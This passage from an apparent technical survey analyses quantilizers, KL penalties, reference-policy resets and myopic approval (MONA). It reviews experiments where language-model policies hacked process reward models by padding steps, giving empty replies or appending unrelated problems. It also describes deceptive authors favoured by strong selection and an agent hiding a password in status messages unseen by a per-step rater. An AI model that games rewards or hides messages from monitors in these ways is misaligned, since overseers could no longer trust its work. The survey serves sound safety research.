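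Nobody knows how to compute this imitator, even approximately, for a large model. An ensemble of models could approximate the plausible set, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend that where catastrophes are possible, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers every relevant hypothesis. If five networks all make the same mistake on some inputs, the minimum of their outputs is still wrong on those inputs.

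A later proposal drops the reference policy but still defers to people in new situations. In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) consider an agent whose real rewards lie between 0 and 1 but which believes that a very large loss is possible. After long experience of good rewards, it has little to gain and much to lose from anything unfamiliar. When its expected reward falls below a threshold, a trusted mentor takes over. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent's own optimization never triggers a simple event before a mentor has, and that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor. This agent isn't computable either.

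### A language model as the reference policy

The reference policy is usually a language model, which has learned from many authors instead of one trusted person. Jermyn's post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* describes how to get a reference policy from such a model. The developer trains it on human text, then gives it a prompt in which the writer is a good person about to explain how they would do a certain task.

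A prompt that introduces its author as good favors those authors the model can imitate whose text would plausibly follow such an introduction. These include people who only think they are good, because they write such introductions too. Also asking for an extremely capable author improves the output, but moves it further from the ordinary behavior that made the model seem trustworthy.

Selecting for high scores then changes the mix of authors again. For any type of author,

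$$P(\text{type}\mid\text{top } q)=\frac{P(\text{type})\,P(\text{top } q\mid\text{type})}{q}.$$

Suppose one proposal in 10,000 imitates an author skilled at deceiving the reader, and half of those proposals score in the top 0.1%. A 0.001-quantilizer would then pick such a proposal 5% of the time, 500 times as often as the model would produce one without selection. A 0.1-quantilizer would pick one at most 0.1% of the time. Jermyn gives the example of a model asked for the work of a great biologist. With mild selection, the model imitates a good biologist on a good day, but with strong selection it may imitate a biologist better than any alive, or a deceptive AI posing as one.

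A commenter replied that this statistical trade-off matters less than whether the training data were already safe. The two are connected because the data determine how common unwanted authors are before any selection. Another commenter pointed out that the quantilizer's guarantee fails if hidden costs have no upper limit. Strictly, the guarantee requires only that their average under the reference policy be finite, but one rare author with catastrophic plans can account for most of that average.

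Judging one step at a time gives a deceptive author less room to mislead the approval model than judging a complete research plan would. But the chosen step becomes part of the transcript, and a language model tends to continue in the voice of the preceding text. If the approval model picks a step because a deceptive author wrote it persuasively, the reference policy will be more likely to propose that author's work at the next step.

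### Meeting halfway

Paul Christiano's essay *Mimicry and meeting halfway* describes another way to keep an agent close to a person, without modeling the person's action probabilities. Christiano wanted a compromise between approval, which suits agents too weak to fool their overseer, and imitation, which suits agents capable enough to copy a person. Real systems may be able to manipulate people in some ways while failing to imitate them in others.

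The method is a game with three players. A person, Hugh, and an agent, Arthur, each attempt a task, and a second AI system, Eva, guesses who produced which result. Arthur is rewarded only for passing as Hugh. Hugh has to complete the task while making his work look as much like Arthur's as possible. If Hugh can solve a problem by an intuitive leap, he might write out small steps instead, because Arthur can learn to produce those.

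Arthur can learn whatever lies in the "intersection" of his abilities and Hugh's, which can be less than either can do alone. For example, if Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, they share no way of moving. The method fails when Eva can divide the ways of doing the task into two groups, one that Hugh can't use and one that Arthur can't use.

Arthur never tries to bring about a result in the world, and Hugh does all the planning for the task. Hugh is very unlikely to do something catastrophic, so if Eva can recognize a catastrophic action, it will attribute that action to Arthur. The developer can also block any action that Eva attributes to Arthur with high confidence.

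Eva in effect estimates a density ratio. If it sees equal numbers of actions from Arthur, the agent, and Hugh, the person, its best estimate of the odds that Arthur took a given action is Arthur's probability of taking it divided by Hugh's. An imitator learns only from Hugh's actions and must guess about everything else, whereas Eva also learns from what Arthur does. If Arthur uses an exploit 1% of the time and Hugh never does, 1,000 rounds will include about ten examples. Eva can still miss exploits that Arthur has rarely tried or that look to it like ordinary human work.

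The scheme also takes a lot of human effort. Christiano suggests running the comparison only on occasional steps, before the agent's action takes effect, with Hugh choosing an action without seeing Arthur's. Hugh also has to understand how Eva recognizes a person's actions, so Eva needs to be transparent or explain its judgments. The trained agent can do no more than the intersection allows, so Christiano would use it to help Hugh in further rounds of training. He is unsure how often that would work.

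### Moving the reference during training

Some developers periodically replace the reference policy with the agent's latest version, as GARDO does for image generators. As with the idealized updates in the previous section, $t$ fully trained rounds with penalty β amount to one round with β/t. The table shows the worked example with β = 2 and a reset after every round:

| Round | Divergence from current reference | Divergence from original reference | Probability of the exploit | Real quality |
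|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.4% | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 1.7% | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 1.20 | 20% | −1.62 |
| 6 | 0.16 | 4.78 | 74% | −7.19 |
| 8 | 0.03 | 6.55 | 96% | −9.60 |

The agent never moves more than 0.2 nats from its current reference, so a developer who monitors only that distance would see nothing wrong. The distance even falls in the last round, because the exploit has become the normal action. The developer can detect the problem by also comparing the agent with the original reference policy, which only requires keeping a copy of that policy and calculating its probabilities for a sample of actions.

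There are good reasons to reset the reference policy when the reward is accurate. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) construct a case in which a simple policy gradient method with a fixed reference makes the best response exponentially rare while the average reward rises. Training then stalls for an exponentially long time. They prove that with resets and a strong penalty in each round, the agent keeps producing the best response at least half as often as the original model for most prompts, and that it converges to the best response in a reasonable time.

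In these theorems, "best" means highest reward. With a learned approval model, the highest-scoring action may be an exploit, and the same proof then guarantees that training will preserve the exploit and eventually settle on it. Under simple policy gradients, rare actions grow more likely only slowly. This is a defect when the reward is accurate, but in the worked example it kept quality high for a long period before the exploit took over.

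Resets are common in the training of reasoning models. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) updated the reference periodically because thousands of training steps can take the agent far from its starting point. *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2025) trained a small model in eight successive runs with a penalty coefficient of only 0.0001, but the penalty still came to dominate the training objective. The team reset the reference when validation scores dropped or stopped improving, or when the divergence suddenly rose, and training recovered. In *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026), which trains models to reason in other languages, removing both the reset and the KL penalty late in training lowered performance substantially, though that test can't separate their effects.

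The NVIDIA model's rewards came from programs that checked its answers, and its developers could use a held-out validation set to tell whether it was improving. If the rewards come from a learned approval model and there is no such check, a sudden rise in divergence may mean that the agent has found an exploit. Resetting the reference policy then would make the exploit part of the new one.

The evidence with learned reward models is mixed. Ackermann and colleagues compared resets with a well-tuned fixed penalty on summaries of Reddit posts, using a larger reward model as the judge. Resets raised the win rate against reference summaries from 62% to 78% for one model, from 69% to 76% for another and from 54% to 70% for a third, and made almost no difference for a fourth. For the model they examined most closely, no fixed β did as well as resets, although in theory a lower β has the same optimum.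 Ackermann and colleagues attribute the gain to long training between resets, which gave the agent time to reach regions where the reward model is more accurate. On a set of general instructions, resets were slightly better than a fixed penalty for one model size and worse for two.

The policy that each round starts from must be sound, even when fresh human judgments are collected every round. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of training and trained a new reward model before each one, with a larger "gold" model standing in for human judges. When each round started from the last round's policy, divergence from the original policy accumulated. A policy that had overoptimized in the second round didn't recover, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds despite the new reward models. Restarting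 every round from the original policy, with the judgments from all rounds combined, gave the most reliable results. Restarting discards what the policy learned in earlier rounds, but the reward model is still trained on the judgments of its mistakes.

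## How limits on single steps add up over a long task

An agent may take dozens or hundreds of steps on one task, so a limit that is strict at each step can still allow large changes over the whole task. KL divergences add up across steps, while density ratios multiply. How dangerous this is depends on whether the harm comes from single steps or from combinations of them.

### Divergences add and density ratios multiply

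Let τ be the complete record of a task, with states $s_1,\dots,s_T$ and actions $a_1,\dots,a_T$. The environment responds to an action in the same way whichever policy chose it, so its probabilities cancel when we compare the two policies:

$$\frac{P_\pi(\tau)}{P_0(\tau)}=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_0(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

Taking logarithms and averaging over the agent's runs gives the chain rule for KL divergence:

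$$D(P_\pi\,\|\,P_0)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[D\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\Big].$$

The divergence at each step is averaged over the states the agent reaches, which may differ from those the reference policy reaches. These averages add up, so a limit of 0.1 nats per step allows 5 nats over 50 steps. In the worked example, the reference policy takes at least one exploit in 4.9% of 50-step tasks. An agent could take at least one in every task with a total divergence of log(1/0.049), or 3.0 nats, which averages 0.06 nats per step.

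Density ratios can grow exponentially with the number of steps. A q-quantilizer makes each action at most 1/q times as likely as the reference policy does, so it can make a sequence of T actions up to $(1/q)^T$ times as likely. For q = 0.1 and 50 steps, that factor is $10^{50}$. If the hidden loss depends on the whole sequence, the bound on expected loss grows by the same factor and becomes too loose to be useful. MIRI lists repeated games among the situations that ordinary quantilizers handle poorly. If each step instead causes its own loss and the agent faces the same situations as the reference policy would, the total expected loss is still at most 1/q times the reference policy's.

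### Fifty steps of the worked example

Suppose the agent faces the same three actions at each of 50 independent steps. If it takes the exploit with probability x at each step, it takes it at least once with probability $1-(1-x)^{50}$. This probability is 4.9% for the reference policy (x = 0.001) and 39.5% for the 0.1-quantilizer (x = 0.01).

To keep the total below 10%, x must be below $1-0.9^{1/50}=0.0021$. Quantilization raises the exploit's probability to 0.001/q, so q must be at least 0.475. This leaves so little optimization that the agent takes the good action only 21% of the time, compared with 9.9% for the reference policy and 99% for the 0.1-quantilizer. Its real quality per step is 0.19, compared with 0.89 for the 0.1-quantilizer. Opryshko and colleagues similarly say that methods that hold an agent near a safe reference suppress hacking but also restrict legitimate improvement.

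Whether a developer should accept that loss depends on what an exploit does. If each exploit does a fixed amount of damage, here 10 points, the expected damage and the expected benefit of good actions both grow in proportion to T. Over 50 steps, the 0.1-quantilizer takes an average of 49.5 good actions and 0.5 exploits, which do 5 points of damage. The ratio of damage to benefit is the same after 5 steps or 5,000, so the developer has no reason to change q based on the length of the task.

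The calculation changes if a single exploit ruins the task. Suppose the task is worth its number of good actions if the agent never takes the exploit, and nothing otherwise. With probability g of the good action at each step, its expected value is

$$T\,g\,(1-x)^{T-1}.$$

For q between 0.1 and 1, both g and x are proportional to 1/q, and the value is highest when x = 1/T. The best q is then T/1,000:

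| Steps | Best q | Value at best q | Value at q = 0.1 | Value under the reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1 | 30.2 | 30.2 | 4.7 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 36.6 | 36.6 | 9.0 |
| 500 | 0.5 | 36.5 | 3.3 | 30.0 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 36.4 | 0.04 | 36.4 |

At 1,000 steps, the reference policy already takes one exploit per task on average, and any quantilization makes the result worse. At 50 steps, strong optimization is worthwhile even though it ruins two tasks in five. If an exploit would also do damage outside the task, such as wiping a company's backups, the developer needs to limit its probability directly, as with the 10% limit above.

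Real steps are seldom independent. Suppose the exploit is available in only one task in ten, and the reference policy takes it at 1% of steps in those tasks. The 0.1-quantilizer then takes it at 10% of steps in those tasks, and almost always at least once per task. Only about 10% of all tasks would contain an exploit, compared with 39.5% if steps were independent. The average number of exploits is the same in both cases, so clustering helps when one exploit ruins a task but not when each exploit adds more damage.

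### Likely steps and unlikely plans

Individually likely actions can form an unlikely policy, which a commenter on Jeremy Gillen's post *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* (2023) calls the classic problem with quantilizers. In the worked example, the reference policy would choose from its top tenth at all 50 steps only once in $10^{50}$ tasks. This rarity is harmless if the steps don't interact, since a plan made of 50 good repairs is also extremely rare.

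Small changes allowed at each step can add up to a large change over a whole task, which is dangerous if the harm lies in the combination of steps. For example, an agent that writes 50 status messages, choosing each time between two phrasings that the reference policy uses equally often, can encode 50 bits, enough for a short password. The reference policy would produce that particular pattern once in about $10^{15}$ tasks, but an agent that at most doubles each phrasing's probability could produce it every time. A rater who judges one message at a time would see nothing wrong. Myopic training removes the incentive to coordinate messages in this way, but harmful combinations can still arise if the approval model makes the same small error at every step.

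Laidlaw and colleagues give an example of such drift in a simulator of patients with diabetes. A flawed reward put too much weight on the cost of insulin, so the agent became slightly more likely to give a little less of it. Its action probabilities stayed close to the reference policy's, but the patients' glucose levels moved far outside the healthy range. They trained their agent on long-term reward, but an approval model that slightly favored low doses at each step could cause the same drift under myopic training.

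They compared penalties on action probabilities with penalties on the *occupancy measure*, which describes how often the agent reaches each state or takes each action there. In the diabetes task, the starting policy's true reward was −72.6 (in thousands). The best KL penalty on actions gave −73.4, and the best KL penalty on state-action occupancy gave −48.9, close to the −43.4 of an agent trained on the true reward. They also proved that almost no penalty on action probabilities alone can guarantee an improvement in true reward over many steps. Penalizing occupancy is harder because the developer can't calculate it directly and has to train a second network to estimate how the agent's states differ from the reference policy's.

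### Quantilizing whole tasks

An agent can avoid the multiplication of density ratios by quantilizing once for the whole task. It ranks complete runs by total approval and picks at random from the top fraction q. No run then becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the reference policy, so the guarantee covers every hidden loss, including losses from combinations of steps. The table compares the two approaches over 50 steps, counting each exploit as −10:

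| Rule | Tasks with an exploit | Good actions per task | Total real quality | KL divergence | Largest density ratio of a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 4.9% | 5.0 | 4.5 | 0 | 1 |
| q = 0.475 at each step | 10.0% | 10.4 | 9.4 | 2.7 | about $10^{16}$ |
| q = 0.1 at each step | 39.5% | 49.5 | 44.5 | 115 | $10^{50}$ |
| q = 0.1 for the whole task | 21.9% | 8.6 | 6.3 | 2.1 | 10 |

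In this example, mild quantilization at each step produces more good actions and fewer exploits than quantilization of the whole task. An exploit adds three points to a run's total approval, and a total of eight or nine is enough to reach the top tenth, so ranking whole runs strongly favors those with an exploit. The whole-task rule protects better against harmful combinations, but none occur here.

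Limiting the whole run also doesn't limit each step. An agent with five points before the last step can reach the top tenth only by taking the exploit, so it always takes it, whereas the reference policy would do so at that step with probability 1 in 1,000. This situation is rare, because the rule makes the agent unlikely to reach the last step with only five points.

Selecting whole runs also takes many samples. An agent would need about $10^{50}$ runs to find one with an action in the top tenth at every step. The shortage of human runs in Carey's experiments was a milder form of this problem. Ranking runs by total approval also brings back the rewards for later steps that MONA removes.

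Gillen proposes sampling a whole-task quantilizer's plan one action at a time. If "top" means that the finished run will be among the top fraction q, the agent chooses each action with probability

$$\pi_0(a_t\mid h_t)\,\frac{P_0(\text{top}\mid h_t,a_t)}{P_0(\text{top}\mid h_t)},$$

where $h_t$ is everything that has happened so far. If the actions affect the hidden cost independently, Gillen expects the result to resemble quantilizing each action separately, and otherwise to resemble quantilizing them jointly. The difficulty is in estimating how likely a partly finished run is to end in the top fraction. The commenter objected that exact ways of splitting up a policy like this are rare, and whether approximate ones preserve the guarantee is an open question.

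Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, found another problem with sampling among high-scoring policies. If one state wrongly gives a high reward and there are many ways to reach it, most of the top policies may get their reward there, and choosing among them at random only changes the route. Their quantilizer has no reference policy to make such routes rare, so they require the policies it samples from to collect their rewards in separate sets of states.

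In the simplest version, the agent visits every state, picks one at random from those whose observed reward is above a threshold, and stays there. If at most 0.1% of states have false rewards and high rewards are common, the agent's long-run average reward is at most 0.06 below the best possible, on a scale from 0 to 1. The guarantee is much weaker if the agent has to keep traveling between rewarding states.

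Everitt and colleagues tested the simple version in a small grid world with one false reward. With four genuine goals, a standard learner earned an average true reward of 0.009, while quantilizers earned 0.67 to 0.77 depending on the threshold. With one genuine goal, the quantilizers earned 0.05 to 0.38. Results also varied widely between runs, because an agent that picked the false reward stayed there.

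### Quantilal control

Vanessa Kosoy's 2018 work on quantilal control falls between limiting single steps and limiting whole runs. Kosoy assumes that the hidden penalty is a sum of penalties for each state the agent visits. Let $\rho_\pi(s)$ be the share of time the agent spends in state $s$, with later visits counting for less, and $\rho_0(s)$ the same for the reference policy. The penalties are unknown, but their average weighted by $\rho_0$ is at most 1. The *quantilal* policy maximizes the worst-case value, over all such penalties, of the reward minus η times the penalty.

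In the worst case, the whole penalty falls on the state whose visits have increased by the largest factor. The policy therefore maximizes

$$\sum_s\rho_\pi(s)R(s)-\eta\,\max_s\frac{\rho_\pi(s)}{\rho_0(s)},$$

where $R(s)$ is the visible reward. This resembles a quantilizer's guarantee of average approval minus k/q, with η in place of k and the largest increase in visits in place of 1/q. The number of steps doesn't appear as an exponent. In the worked example, if each state records only the latest action and η is 0.013, the rule gives the 0.1-quantilizer at every step, however long the task (leaving aside the starting state).

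Kosoy proved several properties of this policy:

- It can ignore the past and choose using only the current state and the time. If later rewards lose value at a constant rate, it doesn't need the time either.
- It may have to choose at random, whereas a maximizer never needs to.
- Its guaranteed value approaches a definite limit as later rewards come to count almost as much as early ones.
- An algorithm can find it in polynomial time, meaning that the computation grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

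The first algorithm found the policy only approximately. In a follow-up, *Computing an exact quantilal policy* (Kosoy, 2018), linear programming finds it exactly. The unknowns are the guaranteed value $V$ and the frequency $\phi(s,a)$ with which the agent takes each action in each state. The program maximizes $V$ subject to

$$V\le\sum_{u,a}\phi(u,a)R(u)-\eta\,\frac{\sum_a\phi(s,a)}{\rho_0(s)}\quad\text{for every state } s \text{ that the reference policy visits}.$$

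Further constraints exclude all other states and ensure that the agent can produce these frequencies by moving through the environment. Dividing each frequency by the total for its state gives the policy.

The method assumes that harm adds up over states, so it doesn't cover the password example, in which no single message does harm. A developer could let a penalty depend on the pattern of messages by defining each state as the full history so far. But the number of states would then grow exponentially with the length of the task, making an algorithm that is polynomial in the number of states impractical. A language model's state is already its full transcript, so its number of states grows this way. The method also requires knowing how the environment responds to actions. Like whole-task quantilization, it plans for later rewards, so it loses the protection of myopic training.

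### Sharing a budget across steps

The simplest way to share a budget is to give every step the same limit. How well this works depends on how the developer measures the budget. If the total KL budget is 2.7 nats, each of 50 steps gets enough to use the mild quantilizer above, which doubles the number of good actions. If the density ratio of the whole run is limited to 10, each step gets a ratio of only $10^{1/50}$, or about 1.05, and the average number of good actions rises from 5.0 to 5.2. The average is 5.8 if one step uses the entire ratio, and 8.6 if the developer quantilizes the whole task.

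Using the same limit at every step restricts optimization unnecessarily when only some steps are dangerous. Suppose an exploit can ruin the task at 10 of the 50 steps, and the developer wants the chance of ruin to be at most 2%. Those 10 steps need a q of about 0.5. If the developer uses that q at every step, the agent takes 10 good actions per task. Lowering q to 0.1 at the 40 safer steps, while keeping 0.5 at the dangerous ones, raises this to about 42 without changing the chance of ruin. The developer has to identify the dangerous steps in advance, for example by the type of tool call, because the approval model's scores may be wrong at exactly those steps.

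A budget can also change during the task if the agent can carry unused KL divergence forward. This has the same weakness as a budget for the average step, because the agent can use most of the budget at a few steps, as the silent teacher did. A pooled budget therefore needs a separate cap on each step.

Renewing the budget only after an outside check is safer. Suppose a person reviews the work after every 10 steps and can undo it. A 0.1-quantilizer takes an exploit in 9.6% of these 10-step blocks, so repeating the bad blocks adds about 11% to the work. The reviewer must recognize exploits that the approval model missed, and can't undo harms such as a leaked password. Everitt and colleagues left open when a quantilizer could safely adjust its own threshold as it learns about its environment.

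## Experiments with learned step scores

Several groups have trained models against learned scores for single steps. In most experiments, the models learned to raise their scores without doing better work. Many of the exploits arose because training passed credit from one step to another. Myopic approval rules that out, but some exploits need only one step. The experiment closest to MONA used too little training to show whether learned approval is safe.

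### Learned approval in Camera Dropbox

Farquhar and colleagues built Camera Dropbox, a small gridworld, to study agents that tamper with sensors. The agent's task is to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera monitors the hole, and the episode ends when it detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera's view with a box, the episode continues and the agent can push both boxes in. Each box adds 1 point and each move subtracts 0.01, so pushing in the second box raises the score even if it takes many extra moves.

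Blocking the camera earns nothing at the time, so an agent that learns only from the current step has no reason to do it. In the original experiments, the approval for each move was exact, because it came from the long-term value of a policy that did the task as intended. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced it with two simple classifiers. Given the time, the state and the move, one classifier predicts the probability that the run will go as intended, and the other predicts the probability of a hack. The approval is the first probability minus the second. The table compares Heath's best run with the results published for the original environment:

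| Training | Hacking | Intended behavior | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% | about 1 million |
| MONA with exact approval | 0% | 99.9% | about 1 million |
| MONA with the best learned approval | 0% | 11.9% | 1,536 |

The 0% for learned approval is weak evidence of safety. Heath's agent received about 1/650 of the original training. If each training step is one move, its 1,536 steps make up only about 31 episodes of the maximum 50 moves. In about 88% of its runs, the agent neither hacked nor did the task as intended, and an agent that seldom gets one box into the hole will hardly ever get two in. Heath acknowledges this problem and that most of the results come from a single random seed.

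A fair comparison needs an agent given ordinary training for the same 1,536 steps. If that agent never hacked either, the 0% hacking rate could be due to the short training. Training with exact approval for 1,536 steps would show how much of the lost performance comes from the classifiers' errors.

Longer training might not recover that performance. When Farquhar and colleagues added noise to the exact approval, the myopic agent did the task less consistently. With heavy noise, the agent needed credit from several later steps to do well, but extending the horizon too far brought the hacking back.

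Heath's approval subtracts the predicted probability of a hack, so it can penalize the hack directly. Even a long run without hacking therefore wouldn't show whether MONA prevents hacks that the overseer can't recognize, which is what Farquhar and colleagues designed it to do.

### Adding up the scores of many steps

Most other experiments train language models on mathematics problems, with a process reward model that scores each step of the reasoning. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024; not the group behind the 2022 scaling laws) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on two rewards, one for a correct final answer and one equal to the sum of the step scores. With only the reward for correct answers, accuracy on a standard mathematics test rose from 24.9% to 30.6%. With the step scores added, it fell to 11.2% after one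 pass through the data.

The scores were never negative, so every extra step raised the total. The model learned to add short, useless steps, some of them a single word or an emoji. In one example, the first five steps scored between 0.93 and 0.98, and three empty steps near the end scored between 0.12 and 0.20. The total reward was 146, which takes more than 140 steps to reach.

Gao, Xu and colleagues tested two remedies. *Clip* subtracts a threshold from each score and sets any positive result to zero, so that extra steps can only lower the total. *Delta* rewards each step with its own score minus the next step's score. If $r_k$ is the score of step $k$ out of $K$, the second-to-last step receives $r_{K-1}$ and the last one receives nothing from the process reward model. The rewards from step $k$ onwards then add up to

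$$(r_k-r_{k+1})+\dots+(r_{K-2}-r_{K-1})+r_{K-1}=r_k.$$

All the later scores cancel, so each step gets credit only for its own score. Accuracy was 30.3% with Clip, 30.7% with Delta and 31.4% with both. Clip and Delta stopped the damage, but the step scores then raised accuracy by less than one percentage point over the reward for correct answers alone.

Delta is close to myopic approval, but the reward for a correct final answer still reaches every step. The step scores also depend on outcomes, because the researchers labeled a step correct if any of eight attempts to continue from it reached the right answer. Farquhar and colleagues exclude this kind of labeling from MONA.

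Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, replaced the sum with the worst score. Their method, PURE, gives every step up to the worst one credit equal to the worst score, and gives the steps after it nothing. The table compares these rules for an invented solution whose four steps score 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.6, ignoring any reward for the final answer:

| Rule | Credit for steps 1 to 4 | Change in step 1's credit if the model adds a fifth step that scores 0.2 |
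|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.4, 1.5, 0.7, 0.6 | +0.2 |
| Clip, with a threshold of 0.5 | −0.4, −0.4, −0.4, 0 | −0.3 |
| Delta | 0.9, 0.8, 0.1, 0 | 0 |
| Worst step (PURE) | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0 | 0 |
| Own score only (myopic) | 0.9, 0.8, 0.1, 0.6 | 0 |

Summing the step scores gives the poor third step more credit than the better fourth step and rewards padding. According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), summing also lets a model make up for wrong steps with a few high-scoring ones. PURE removes that incentive but penalizes the first two steps for the third step's error, while myopic credit avoids both problems.

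Cheng and colleagues trained their process reward model on human judgments of individual steps, so its scores are closer to an overseer's approval than scores based on outcomes are. With summed scores, training collapsed by step 25. The 7-billion-parameter policy learned to write high-scoring steps about how to approach the problem without solving it. Its average over five benchmarks fell from 39.5 before training to about 30 by training step 80. With PURE, the average reached 49.3, slightly above the 48.3 from training on checked answers alone.

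PURE delayed hacking but did not prevent it. Around step 270, the policy began to give empty replies or irrelevant ones such as "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday." The process reward model reads from left to right, so its high scores for these harmless openings could not reflect the missing solution. Adding checked answers for a tenth of the problems kept training stable and raised the average to 53.3. Myopic credit would not fix this exploit, because a single step is enough to earn the high score.

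In other runs, the policy put its whole solution into one very long step because the researchers had first calculated the baseline per step, which penalized solutions with more steps. The baseline is the average that training subtracts to decide whether a result was better than expected. Calculating it per token solved the problem.

### Exploits that depend on the reward formula

Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, found a different exploit for nearly every way of turning step judgments into a reward. To train their process reward models, they had a language model check each solution 16 times and took a majority vote on every step. The best of these models writes an explanation before judging each step. They then used the models to train a policy with 7 billion parameters under four reward formulas:

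| Reward | Exploit | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict on the whole solution | Appending an unrelated problem that the policy could solve | Strict format rules |
| 60% verdict, 40% share of correct steps | Splitting simple operations into many steps | Using the verdict alone |
| Credit from the verdict only for steps whose own label agrees with it | Writing more and more steps | Step penalties |
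| 80% credit from the verdict, 20% from step labels divided by the number of steps | Putting the whole solution into one step | Step penalties |

The first exploit did the most damage. In one example, the policy was asked how many minutes a walk takes. It gave the wrong answer, 2.5, then did an unrelated calculation, multiplying a matrix by a number, and received the full reward. Rewards reached their maximum within 50 to 100 training steps, while accuracy on the benchmarks fell to almost zero. With format rules that allowed exactly one answer and no text after it, training with the best process reward model raised average accuracy on six benchmarks from 34.5% to 47.4%, compared with 43.9% for training on correct answers.

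The second formula rewarded padding because extra easy steps reduce the weight of a mistake. A solution with one wrong step out of five has 80% correct steps, and adding 15 trivial steps raises that to 95%. The policy's solutions to one problem grew from 19 steps early in training to 39 later. The third formula failed because the process reward model found few errors in long solutions, so almost every step kept its credit.

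The fourth formula favored putting everything into a single step. With five correct steps, each earns 0.2 and is also credited with the 0.2 from every later step, so the steps receive 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 before normalization. If the policy writes only one step, all of its text receives 1. Rahman and colleagues observed this exploit, and the growth in steps under the third formula, in runs without step penalties. They don't specify the penalties, so this remedy is harder to assess than the format rules.

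In all four formulas, credit passed from one step to another. Myopic approval would remove the reward for changing the number of steps, since no step's credit depends on how many others there are. It might not stop the policy from writing trivial steps, because a step that restates the problem is correct and a scorer that checks only correctness will rate it highly. MONA's approval should instead reward progress on the task. Appending could also raise the score within a single step, for example if a coding agent added a correct but irrelevant function to a faulty patch.

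The process reward models from Cheng's and Rahman's groups did better than earlier open models at finding the first error in a solution, but policies still exploited both. According to *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026), the usual tests measure how well a model locates errors or ranks correct solutions above incorrect ones, not what happens when a solution is optimized against the model's score.

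### Attacks on process reward models

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, searched for such weaknesses deliberately. They first edited solutions and checked how the scores changed. Rephrasing a solution rightly had little effect on its score. But removing the question lowered the average score by only 0.20 for the Skywork model and 0.07 for the Qwen model, even though the input no longer showed what the solution was supposed to answer.

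Next, they used the models' gradients to search for strings of 100 tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. On a small version of Skywork, the best string raised the average score from 0.24 to 0.95 on the eight solutions used in the search, and from 0.31 to 0.92 on eight others. The attack was less effective on a larger version, where scores were below 0.4 even after the attack. For Qwen, which scores a solution by its worst step, the strings found by the search lowered the average score on the original eight solutions.

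Finally, they trained a policy with 1.5 billion parameters on problems from the AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, with the scores as its only reward. With the small Skywork model, the reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded 4%. With Qwen, the reward reached its maximum within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero, because the policy had learned to write only one sentence, promising to solve the problem step by step.

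Worst-step scoring therefore resisted the search for strings but failed in training. This is probably because the search could only add text to a flawed solution, so the wrong step remained and kept the score low. The trained policy could leave out every step, including the wrong one. Tiwari and colleagues attribute the resistance to the scoring rule, but the models also differed in their training and in where the attack inserted its text, so the comparison doesn't isolate the rule's effect.

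To see how much of Skywork's higher reward came from style, the researchers had another language model rephrase the trained policy's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. The average score fell from 0.64 to 0.47, compared with 0.25 for the untrained policy, so about 43% of the gain depended on wording. These experiments clearly show that training can inflate step scores, but they are weaker evidence that it destroys ability, because a model this small can solve hardly any AIME problems even before training. Each reward also covered a whole solution, so credit was again shared across steps.

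### Evidence on the four limits

Of the experiments here, only Heath's pilot and the two-step language-model experiments by Farquhar and colleagues kept all credit within one step. Farquhar and colleagues trained a model to write code or judge loan applications, and they designed the experiments to reveal hacks across steps, not exploits of the judge that scored the first step. In the loan experiment, that judge may have exerted little pressure. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalizing them, and the agent with ordinary training still didn't mention it.

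**KL penalties.** Several of these experiments used a KL penalty, but the researchers kept its coefficient fixed, so the results don't show how much it helped. The direct comparisons of penalty strengths described earlier used scores for whole responses. Gao, Xu and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.1, while Cheng and colleagues and Rahman and colleagues both used 0.001. Even 0.1 was far too low for summed scores. A correct five-step solution earned about 10 points and the padded one earned 146, a difference large enough to offset 1,360 nats of divergence. With Delta, the step scores can add at most 1 point, which offsets only 10 nats, so the same coefficient does limit divergence.

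A penalty also relies on exploits being rare at the start, and step scores may make rare behavior easier to learn. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for producing a particular sentence. With an all-or-nothing reward, a model that initially produced the sentence about 3.5% of the time learned to produce it, but a smaller model that started at about 0.5% did not. They argue that accurate partial credit can teach a model behavior it almost never showed before training. An approval model that gives partial credit for partial exploits could lead the agent towards full exploits in the same way.

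Cheng and colleagues used best-of-n sampling, in which their process reward model chose the best of 1,024 complete solutions per problem rather than selecting single steps. Accuracy rose from 83.9% to 91.6% on school mathematics and from 42.4% to 62.6% on harder problems. This selection helped at a distance of at most 5.9 nats from the reference policy, although longer training against the same scorer led to empty replies. The study of turn-level best-of-n for language-model agents, discussed earlier, selected at each step and involved no training, so no credit passed between steps. It found little reward hacking, but it examined only successful attempts.

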